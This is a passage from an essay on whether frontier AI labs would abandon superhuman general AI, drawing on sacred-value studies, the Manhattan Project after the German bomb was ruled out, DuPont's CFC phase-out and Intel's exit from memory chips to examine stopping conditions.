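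A small share can still matter if it includes the people in charge. Those who held the programme sacred were more religious and more nationalistic than other participants, and felt closer to the regime. Iranian leaders had for years called the programme an inalienable right and compared the dispute to the country's struggle to nationalise its oil. Nobody measured opinion before those speeches, so the surveys can't show that the speeches made the programme sacred. But the surveys suggest that a means of generating electricity can come to stand for a nation's independence. That weakens the reassuring argument that AGI can't be sacred to the labs because they describe it as a means to other things.

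### Is AGI sacred inside the labs?

A search found no survey, interview study or ethnography that measures whether lab staff hold AGI sacred, though one may exist. The evidence so far consists of remarks by leaders, insiders, journalists and critics.

Some of those remarks do sound religious. Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, compares AGI's role in the industry to that of Christianity in the European empires and calls OpenAI its "chief evangelist". *Are you feeling it?* likens belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, partly because it offers hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a comparison with cults in Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), the critic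 Émile Torres links all the frontier labs to a group of futurist beliefs. The article also quotes Altman's remark that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants".

This is weak evidence. Most of it comes from critics, and people often use religious language loosely, as when they call football stadiums cathedrals. Someone can describe AGI as salvation and still give up on building it after learning that it won't save anyone.

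In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls someone in AI whose worry about the world after AGI was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" The person meant humans. Evidence that AGI might end human control would not give this person a reason to stop. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, but believes it makes safety harder to discuss.

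How colleagues treat someone who suggests stopping would be a better sign of whether a lab holds its goal sacred. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008) says that communities regard people who ask what is so special about a sacred value as stupid or ill-intentioned outsiders. Interviews with lab staff who questioned the goal in 2026 are therefore better evidence than anyone's metaphors.

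The leaders' statements point mostly the other way. Altman and Brockman rank human control above superintelligence, and Amodei has said what would make Anthropic stop. When they argue against stopping, they appeal to consequences, such as what authoritarian states would do or which benefits the world would lose. The liberal students in the insurance experiment, by contrast, didn't contest the figures but said it was wrong to use them. Hanselmann and Tanner add in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that a sacred value can make a decision easier, because people who refuse to weigh it have less to decide. Amodei's "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all doesn't sound like an easy decision. One essayist, who apparently works at a lab, reports in TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that many colleagues they admire are "deeply uneasy about the possibility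 of being wrong".

These signs can mislead too, because a lab can weigh risks openly and never question the goal, like the imaginary committee with its 20 risk reports. Lab leaders can also argue from consequences to justify a commitment they hold for other reasons. One test would be to ask them what they would do if every rival verifiably stopped. Anyone who builds AGI only because others would build it less safely should then be willing to stop. Those who would carry on must have another reason, perhaps the expected benefits or that AGI is sacred to them.

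AI engineers can work for money and still hold a taboo on selling AGI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes engineers who move constantly between employers and worry about their financial security even after lucrative careers. They plainly don't think it shameful to take money for building AI, but a taboo on selling AGI would forbid taking money to abandon it. Similarly, a priest can accept a salary, or move to a richer parish, and still refuse to renounce God for cash.

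On balance, the public evidence suggests that most of the people who run the labs can at least discuss giving up AGI, and it doesn't show that AGI is sacred to them. But it can't rule out a devoted minority, and a minority that controlled a lab's board would be enough to stop that lab from reconsidering.

### If human survival is the sacred value

The labs' language may instead mean that they hold human life sacred and value AGI because they expect it to cure diseases or protect people from worse-run AI projects. In that case, stopping and building would both put lives at risk, and the choice between them would be tragic. Lab leaders could then think about it for as long as they liked without seeming disloyal, which would make it easier to reconsider.

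This reading also suits the labs. To a hostile observer, a company that risks everyone's life for revenue is making a taboo trade-off of the worst kind. If the company instead describes a choice between lives that AI might end and lives that disease will end, it presents the same decision as a tragic trade-off. The description may still be accurate, because people do die of diseases that better AI might cure. But McGraw and colleagues' results suggest that an audience alert to the company's motives will be harder to persuade.

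Whether the choice is tragic depends on whether the cures need superhuman general AI. If specialised medical systems of the kind Suleyman proposes could find most of them, a lab could save those patients and avoid most of the danger. It would give up some profit and prestige, and perhaps some speed. Patients die while they wait, but delaying some cures is a much smaller loss than having none.

### Payments, penalties and concessions

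If AGI is an ordinary goal, paying labs to give it up, or fining them if they don't, should make them more willing to do so. But if some people hold it sacred, payments and fines may harden their resistance, while an appeal to another sacred value may soften it.

The best evidence for this comes from a harsher dispute, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students responded to hypothetical peace deals. All the participants opposed the compromises in the deals, but only some rejected them no matter how great the benefit to their people. Adding a benefit such as $1 billion a year made those absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition, but had the opposite effect on the others.

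In two of the experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace instead of money, and it backfired in the same way. Telling a devoted AGI researcher that stopping would make everyone safer could therefore fail to persuade them if they hear it as another bribe.

Absolutists did soften when the other side gave up something it held sacred. Settlers, for example, responded better to a deal if Palestinians renounced their right of return, and Palestinian students responded better if Israel renounced its claim to the West Bank. Among the students, such concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Participants didn't think the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so they seem to have cared about the sacrifice itself. The nearest equivalent between labs would be a rival publicly giving up superintelligence. That would weaken the argument that others will build it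 anyway, so it could also persuade people who don't hold AGI sacred.

There is less evidence that appealing to another of a person's own sacred values would work. Tetlock's findings on organ sales support the idea, and so does the example of Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in *Reframing Sacred Values*. Sadat recalled that his country had regarded Israel as "taboo", but he came to see his peace mission there as "truly sacred".

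Offering material benefits can still win over most people, even if it hardens a minority's opposition. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. Their favourite deals included practical gains such as freedom of movement.

Researchers could test the prediction in the labs fairly cheaply. They could ask lab staff the four-answer question from the Iranian surveys, replacing the nuclear programme with "superhuman general AI", and then show each person one version of an agreement under which all labs stop. The versions would add either a payment, a fine for refusing, or a public sacrifice by a rival. If the payment and the fine lowered approval only among people who would refuse to stop at any price, those people would be treating AGI as a sacred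 value. *The price of your soul* describes a stricter method, in which participants could auction their stated answers for real money or refuse to sell. The answers they treated as sacred were 96.4% consistent when retested 6 to 14 months later.

Even a clear result would only show people's attitudes to a hypothetical offer. A large enough fine might infuriate a lab's staff and still stop the training run, because the company needs money to buy chips regardless of what its employees hold sacred.

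## The Manhattan Project after the German bomb was ruled out

Nobody has seen what the frontier labs would do if their rivals stopped. But the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced a similar situation in the winter of 1944–45. Many of them, including refugees from the Nazis, had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Then the Allies learned that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one. The project continued, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima nine months later.

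### What the Allies learned, and who heard

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They kept up some research but never built an industry around it. The Allies didn't know this. In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe and look for German nuclear work.

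The team reached Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers there, left by German physicists, which showed that Germany had no practical way to enrich uranium. He concluded that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" within a reasonable time.

Some doubt remained for a few months. Germany's surprise offensive that December embarrassed Allied intelligence, and investigators checked whether an unusually destructive V-2 rocket near Antwerp had been a small nuclear weapon. In April 1945 Alsos took apart the German experimental reactor it had found in a cellar.

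It is less clear when the scientists heard that the German bomb had been ruled out. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris writes that Groves himself became certain of this at the end of November or in early December. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working, though Goudsmit probably told some of them. Robert Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled that he and his colleagues understood only "at the end of the war" how little the Germans had achieved.

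### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team under James Chadwick. He had reasoned that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Late that year Chadwick told him that the Germans weren't working on one. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat gave his reasons for leaving in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay that the museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books,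 security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide.

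Rotblat's account is a memoir published forty years after the events, and it draws partly on conversations from long after the war. Having left, he also had some reason to remember those who stayed as curious or timid. Why he left is also disputed. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, gives the usual version, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German threat had gone. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was pushed out. In December 1944 French scientists on the British side of the project wanted to visit their old chief in Paris, a known Communist. This caused a row between Washington and London, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone from his team who wasn't British, including Rotblat, who had refused to give up his Polish nationality.

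Rotblat himself had warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble". The two explanations are compatible, since Rotblat could have wanted to leave while the project's managers also wanted him gone. But if Brown is right, even the one famous departure is not a clear example of someone quitting because the reason for the work had disappeared.

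Rotblat wrote that in March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Norris found that Groves was at Los Alamos in late March, which fits this account, while Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Either way, Rotblat, the scientist most willing to act on the evidence, stayed for another eight or nine months. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted the German threat almost from his arrival, when he saw how enormous an effort the bomb required even from the Americans. He kept working because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut.

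### Wilson's meeting

Rotblat had worked in Wilson's group at Los Alamos. Some weeks or months after Rotblat left, Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* (1982), Wilson dated the meeting to some time between January and April 1945 and remembered perhaps twenty people attending. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had warned Wilson that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Oppenheimer then came and dominated the discussion.

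Wilson and his colleagues discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. If the delegates planned the peace without knowing that atomic bombs were possible, their plan would be worth little. Wilson's colleagues suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war if it could. The group agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that the world would know about it when making peace.

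The argument was serious, but nobody had joined the Manhattan Project to inform the United Nations. Wilson himself said, "We came to the rationalization". The new reason also came with a deadline, which passed when the delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June. The first bomb test was still nearly three weeks away, but work continued.

### From Germany's surrender to Hiroshima

The best-known protests came after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, mainly from the project's laboratory in Chicago. On 11 June a committee led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a report that warned of an arms race and proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before any use against Japan.

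On 16 July the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test. The next day is the date on the final version of a petition to President Truman by Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had urged Roosevelt to take up atomic research in 1939. Szilard and his fellow signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Truman never saw the petition. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

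Franck and Szilard were trying to change the conditions for using the bomb. By then it was almost too late to object to building it. Some of Rotblat's colleagues had meant to join the debate after seeing the test, which left them 21 days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### How one reason replaced another

The scientists never had to decide whether the war with Japan or the founding of the United Nations would have justified starting a bomb project. They were already building the bomb, so a new reason only had to be good enough to keep them from leaving. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Wellerstein, who describes the change from a deterrent against Germany to a first-strike weapon against Japan as "not an abrupt shift, but a gradual one". He adds that this makes scientists such as Szilard look as if they had changed their minds, when the project's goals had changed.

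A reason that replaces the original one can still be good. The project cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak, and the war with Japan might not have justified an effort of that size in 1942. By the winter of 1944–45 the main factories were largely standing, so the remaining cost of a bomb for use against Japan was much lower. It can be sensible to finish something that one wouldn't have started, and doing so isn't necessarily the sunk cost effect. But this reasoning applies only to the money. The government had already spent most of it, while the deaths and the arms race were still entirely in the future, so anyone deciding whether to continue had to count them in full, as at the start.

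Secrecy made that harder. According to an interview on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Oppenheimer had won an argument with Groves over whether the scientists could talk to one another, so discussion within Los Alamos was fairly open, but much of what the scientists needed to know was known only elsewhere. Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and heard talk of a demonstration, but he didn't know that the Chicago scientists had formally proposed one to the government. When Szilard wanted to see Roosevelt in March 1945, Einstein (1945), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, had to introduce him without knowing what Szilard planned to say. Security officers had also forbidden Rotblat, a member of Wilson's group, to tell the rest of the group, the people most interested in the question, why he had left.

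The government decided what to do with the bomb. The scientists at Wilson's meeting had agreed to build it for a demonstration, but the government dropped bombs on two cities without demonstrating one first. The scientists couldn't make anyone else act on their reasons for working. They could have left together, which would at least have caused delay. If Norris is right about why Groves limited the news from Germany, Groves was worried about that.

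### Were Japan and the Soviet Union reason enough?

The German threat was never the government's only reason for the project. On 18 September 1944, two months before Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They also agreed to keep developing atomic energy together after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes.

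In April 1945, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the project's purpose was to win "the present war" sooner, with fewer American deaths, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. On this view, the government lost one of several reasons for the project in November 1944 and judged that the rest were sufficient. Japan was still fighting, and the Soviet Union would be a powerful rival after the war. Continuing for those reasons would not be inertia, even if the judgement was wrong.

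The documents support this reading of the leaders, but they are much weaker evidence about the scientists, most of whom had no access to them. A CERN Courier article calls it "perhaps remarkable" that so few at Los Alamos questioned the work, given that Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew Japan couldn't build a bomb of its own.

Even Roosevelt and Churchill wrote of what to do "when" a bomb was available, and left open only whether to use it. On 25 April 1945, Secretary of War Stimson told Truman that no other nation could build one for some years, though others eventually would (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945). Fear of being overtaken was therefore no reason to hurry that spring. The hurry came from the wish to use the bomb in the current war. Wellerstein objects to the popular story of a narrowly won race with Germany partly because people use it to "paper over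 the moral questions on the American side" (*Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, 2016).

### The comparison with AI

William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI before resigning, used to imagine himself as a physicist in the 1940s. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he hopes that he would have left with Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition, and he proposes rules for people who join a race. He says they should set stopping conditions, plan how to act on them, and keep checking how close their rivals are so that they don't "race [their] own shadow". He thinks it unrealistic for an AI lab to send everyone home, but says it could stop making its models more intelligent and work on making them more reliable instead.

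If the scientists at Los Alamos had written such a rule about Germany in 1943, the Strasbourg papers would have satisfied it, and anyone who wanted to continue because of Japan would have had to argue for that openly. But Groves controlled who saw the papers, and a stopping condition does little if the person who most wants to continue also controls access to the evidence.

The comparison with AI labs has limits. The labs have real rivals with products on sale, so their argument about rivals hasn't collapsed as the argument about a German bomb did. The Los Alamos scientists also worked in wartime, when leaving could look like deserting the soldiers in the Pacific, and for a government that could continue the project whatever they thought. A lab's employees can resign more easily, as some have, and its board can end the lab's own work. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence of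 how staff come to accept a new reason for their work than of what a board would do.

The largest difference is that a finished atomic bomb did nothing until someone ordered its use. Scientists who put off the debate until after Trinity still had three weeks before Hiroshima, but people who waited to see whether a superhuman AI was controllable might have no time if it wasn't. Trinity carried one comparable risk, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but physicists could calculate that risk beforehand. Saunders would have accepted the test based on their calculations, though a reader of his essay replied that Enrico Fermi and others were still rechecking them on the day of the test. Saunders thinks a theory of AI precise enough for that kind of calculation is probably impossible.

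## DuPont's promise to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1975 DuPont, an American chemical company, announced that it was prepared to stop making some of its chemicals if evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. None of the scientists at Los Alamos had made a similar promise to stop if Germany turned out to have no bomb. DuPont did eventually stop, but it took almost thirteen years to decide that the evidence was good enough.

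The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which DuPont sold under the name Freon. They are cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy about a thousand ozone molecules, according to *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975). Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and scientists expected that losing some ozone would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

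### From the pledge to the phase-out

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. On 30 June 1975, DuPont ran an almost full-page advertisement in the New York Times. In the advertisement, as quoted by Lubkin, the company said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". It added that waiting the "three years needed to develop definitive information" would do no significant harm.

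DuPont also began looking for substitutes. *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (Ward, 1976), by a DuPont chemist, called the search a contingency plan and reported that the company had already made all the major aerosol products with two alternative propellants. *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993) puts DuPont's spending on substitutes in the late 1970s at $15 million, while *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) puts it at about $70 million.

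The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses. DuPont helped set up a lobby group of CFC makers and users to oppose the limits. Then Ronald Reagan won the presidency, the threat of regulation receded, and DuPont all but stopped its research on substitutes. The Academy cut its estimate of the loss to between 2% and 4% only after that, in 1982 and 1983.

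In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that no model had predicted. The following year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. In September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions but maintained that current levels posed no immediate hazard. A year later the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, committing them to cut CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

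In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's conduct, quotes his letter of 4 March, in which he wrote that DuPont "stands by its 1975 commitment", but that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. He added that there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone.

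On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Steed and McFarland recommended that DuPont give up CFCs. Senior management agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would end production.

DuPont did not end production that spring. It gave no timetable at first (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*), then aimed for 2000. In 1991, after more bad news about ozone, it moved the date up to 1996 (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)).

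### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, one of its managers, told Congress that during the week of the decision nobody had discussed the effect on "the financial end of the business." The timing partly supports him. The obvious change between Heckert's letter and the announcement was the panel's report. CFCs did not become less profitable in that time, and the substitutes came no closer to being ready. The Senate ratified the Montreal Protocol that month, but DuPont already supported the treaty, which required only a 50% cut.

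Yet in 1980 DuPont had responded to the Academy's prediction of a 16% ozone loss by lobbying against regulation. It decided to leave the business in 1988, in response to a measured loss of at most 3%. Measurements are more convincing than predictions, which may explain part of the difference, but by 1988 DuPont also had commercial reasons to leave that it had lacked in 1980.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's promise mainly by the money it could make from substitutes. The two main CFCs had earned little profit since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and little power to raise prices. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. A company that sold a third of the old volume at five times the old price would take in about two-thirds more. Customers would not pay that price while they could still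 buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. The head of its Freon division spoke of "a tremendous market potential" once regulation removed most of a $3 billion business.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, disputes the popular story that DuPont already had its substitutes. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont told people in 1979 that alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. It repeated this in 1986, having done no more research in between. The important technical advances began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to the 50% cut. Parson thinks that DuPont "reacted in panic" to the Trends Panel.

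He traces the rumour of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. This seems to be a paper that Maxwell co-wrote. The 1997 study claims only that DuPont had identified promising chemicals and made limited progress with them.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks Parson overstates his case. In a reply in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), he points out that DuPont had patented a process for making the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980. But two days after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported company officials as saying that alternatives for the key uses were still at least five years off. DuPont had good reason to think it could make substitutes and sell them profitably, but it did not yet have them. It was also partly wrong about the market, because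 electronics firms, which had bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or changed their process so the boards needed no cleaning.

The treaty mattered to DuPont because an earlier ban in only one country had put that country's producers at a disadvantage. After the American aerosol ban, European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. In 1986 DuPont insisted that only joint action by governments would work, and it supported the Montreal Protocol on the understanding that European producers would gain no advantage from it. DuPont's 1988 announcement went further than the treaty required, and the company made it alone. By then the industry expected CFCs to disappear eventually. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that if they hesitated, another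 producer would quit first and get the credit.

CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, providing less than 2% of its total earnings at the time of the announcement, according to a review of Sharon Roan's book *Ozone Crisis* in Multinational Monitor (1990). DuPont could therefore afford to stop making them, but this can't explain the timing, because the company had defended CFCs for more than a decade when it could easily have survived without them.

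The Trends Panel's findings best explain why DuPont acted in March 1988 rather than some years later. The treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes best explain why its managers could accept those findings within a week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made its decision in 1986 and that the panel only hastened its exit. Heckert's letter is hard to reconcile with that view, because the senators had just given DuPont an ideal opportunity to announce a complete exit if it had already planned one. But the panel's findings may have moved managers partly because they knew such findings would bring stricter regulation, and the dates don't distinguish that motive from concern about the ozone layer.

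### Who decided what counted as evidence

The pledge of 1975 was a stopping condition of a sort, since it named a finding and an action. It did not say what made evidence "reputable" or who would decide, so the decision fell to DuPont. The company's public statements over the following years show how it used that freedom:

| Date | What DuPont said about the evidence |
|---|---|
| June 1975 | It would act on "reputable evidence" of a health hazard, and definitive information would take three years |
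| Mid-1976 | It would need "creditable scientific evidence" that its products "must be restricted" |
| 1979 | Nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion |
| September 1986 | There was no immediate hazard, and resolving the key uncertainties could take decades |
| 4 March 1988 | Nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone |

By 1979 DuPont was asking for evidence of a measured loss of ozone, which the original wording had not required. Ozone levels naturally vary so much that a loss of one or two per cent could go unnoticed for years. Lubkin gives typical daily swings of 10% in winter at middle latitudes. CFCs also rise through the atmosphere so slowly that ozone would continue to fall for a decade or more after production stopped. A National Academy panel had warned in July 1975, within weeks of the advertisement, that anyone who waited for a measured loss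 would be too late to prevent worse ones.

Each delay looked harmless on its own. Ward argued in 1976 that waiting until 1978 would destroy at most an extra 0.5% of the world's ozone. American aerosols would destroy about 0.1%, which would expose people to as much extra ultraviolet light as moving eight miles south. This was a reasonable argument for waiting two years, but it was just as good in 1978 and 1980, and six such delays would destroy roughly 3%.

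DuPont also supplied some of the evidence it was assessing. The Academy's 1983 report suggested that ozone loss might be modest if CFC production stayed flat, and DuPont repeatedly told scientists at meetings that the market was "mature". But output was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in roughly a decade. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed the company, later told Linden that its representatives "were stating lies".

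DuPont's officials said they hadn't known about the growth until 1986. One explained that "if you smoothed the data between 1980 and 1983, you had a flat market". Those years included a deep recession, which lowered the later figures. He may have been sincere, since the unnoticed bias that Schultze and colleagues describe can easily affect which years someone chooses to smooth.

The company's knowledge also influenced judgments about substitutes. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson's article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two studies from 1979 that relied partly on industry experts. One concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the other by at most 50%. Critics lacked the technical knowledge to show otherwise. When the Montreal Protocol set up an independent technology panel in 1988, the panel's organisers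 at first excluded CFC producers and recruited mainly from companies that used the chemicals. The panel repeatedly found that faster cuts were possible, and it was usually right.

In DuPont's defence, the science was uncertain, and for a few years it became more reassuring. The company also helped to pay for research that could have shown its own product was harmful. When it finally acted, it did so on evidence of ozone loss, without waiting for evidence of extra cancers. The pledge also had some effect, because the senators could hold DuPont to it. Heckert reaffirmed the promise when he could have told them that CFCs were too useful to give up. He justified his refusal by saying that a measurement was missing, which made the refusal very hard to maintain when the panel published one 11 days later.

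But the delay added to the damage. Factories around the world produced nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, according to Linden, and those chemicals kept rising into the stratosphere long after the phase-out.

### What a sharper promise would have said

DuPont could have specified who would judge the evidence, how much ozone loss would require it to act, and how soon it would stop production. For example, it could have promised in 1975 to stop making its two main CFCs within five years of any National Academy report that estimated the eventual ozone loss at 5% or more. The 16% estimate would have met that condition by 1980, and production would have ended by about 1985, the year the ozone hole became known.

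The Academy's lower estimates would then have appeared halfway through the phase-out, and DuPont would surely have asked to be released from its promise. The published figures would have supported that request, although the predicted ozone loss would have been higher with a realistic growth rate. So the promise would also have needed a rule for what happens when the evidence improves, and a requirement that the estimate use production figures from someone other than the producers.

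The promise should also have covered work on substitutes. If DuPont had continued the ten years of research it called for in 1979, it would have finished in 1989, just when it needed the results. Stopping the research made the pledge more expensive to keep. A company that promises to stop under certain circumstances but doesn't prepare to stop will have a strong practical argument for waiting when those circumstances arise.

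Finally, "stop production" could mean closing the factories at once or phasing out production as replacements arrived. DuPont chose the second meaning in 1988. This was sensible because hospitals and food shops needed refrigeration, but the public could not have known in 1975 which meaning the company intended.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop leaves even more up to the company than DuPont's did, because DuPont tied its promise to evidence that outsiders could examine.

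### How a frontier lab differs

DuPont remained a chemical company after it gave up ozone-depleting chemicals. It also sold nylon and Lycra, and it hoped to keep its refrigeration customers by selling them substitutes. A lab that gave up superhuman general AI would lose the aim its founders built it around. It would also have much more to lose than DuPont, which got only 2% of its earnings from the chemicals. Since DuPont still took thirteen years to give them up, a vague promise from a lab deserves less confidence than DuPont's did.

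The labs also have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol. When DuPont's managers agreed to stop making the chemicals, they knew that a treaty already bound their competitors to halve production. A lab that stopped today would have to trust that its rivals would follow.

The danger from CFCs also grew slowly. Scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere and compare ozone levels from one decade to the next, and after the first few per cent of the loss, people could still prevent the rest. Smaller failures may provide warnings about advanced AI too, but a lab that waited until the harm had been measured, as DuPont did, might have no time left to act.

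## Intel, Ørsted and Polaroid: leaving the founding business

CFCs were only a sideline for DuPont, and few companies have given up the business they were founded on. Intel came close to doing so in 1985, when it left the main market for memory chips, which it had created. The Danish energy company Ørsted sold its founding oil and gas business in 2017. Polaroid needed to move from instant film to digital cameras. It developed the technology but went bankrupt.

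### How Intel's factories left memory first

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968 to make computer memory out of silicon chips. Most computers then stored data in magnetic cores, and there was almost no market for silicon memory. Andy Grove, who joined on the first day and later ran the company, wrote that even ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories". His memoir, *Only the Paranoid Survive*, is the main source for what Intel's leaders were thinking, and Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* quotes it at length.

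Intel's most important memory product was DRAM, a type of chip that must constantly refresh its data to keep it. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80% in the 1970s to only 2% to 3% by 1984, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. American rivals took some of that market first, and then Japanese companies arrived with better factories. In 1986 about 75% of the chips from a Japanese production line worked, 15 percentage points more than the American average, according to Lécuyer's *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019).

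Intel's leaders were slow to accept this. They attributed Japanese success to subsidies, easy capital and a closed home market, while executives at nearby National Semiconductor had recognised the threat by 1977. Grove recalled that when managers at Hewlett-Packard reported that Japanese chips were more reliable, Intel "vigorously attacked the ominous data". It began to work on quality only after confirming that the reports were roughly right.

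Meanwhile, Intel's factories were already shifting away from memory chips. Robert Burgelman, a management professor at Stanford, traced how this happened in *Fading Memories* (1994). Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips, and a factory can process only a limited number. Intel had to divide its wafers between memory chips and microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations. Its rule was to maximise the profit margin on each wafer, and production planners and finance staff applied it in routine meetings.

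Japanese companies then cut their prices. Grove had seen a memo in which one of them told its sales staff to quote 10% below Intel's price, and to go down another 10% if Intel responded. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chips on a wafer sell for $1,000 and cost $600 to make. After three cuts of 10% they sell for $729, and the margin has fallen from $400 to $129. Microprocessors were more profitable, especially after IBM chose Intel's for its personal computer, so the planners, following the rule, gave them more and more of the wafers.

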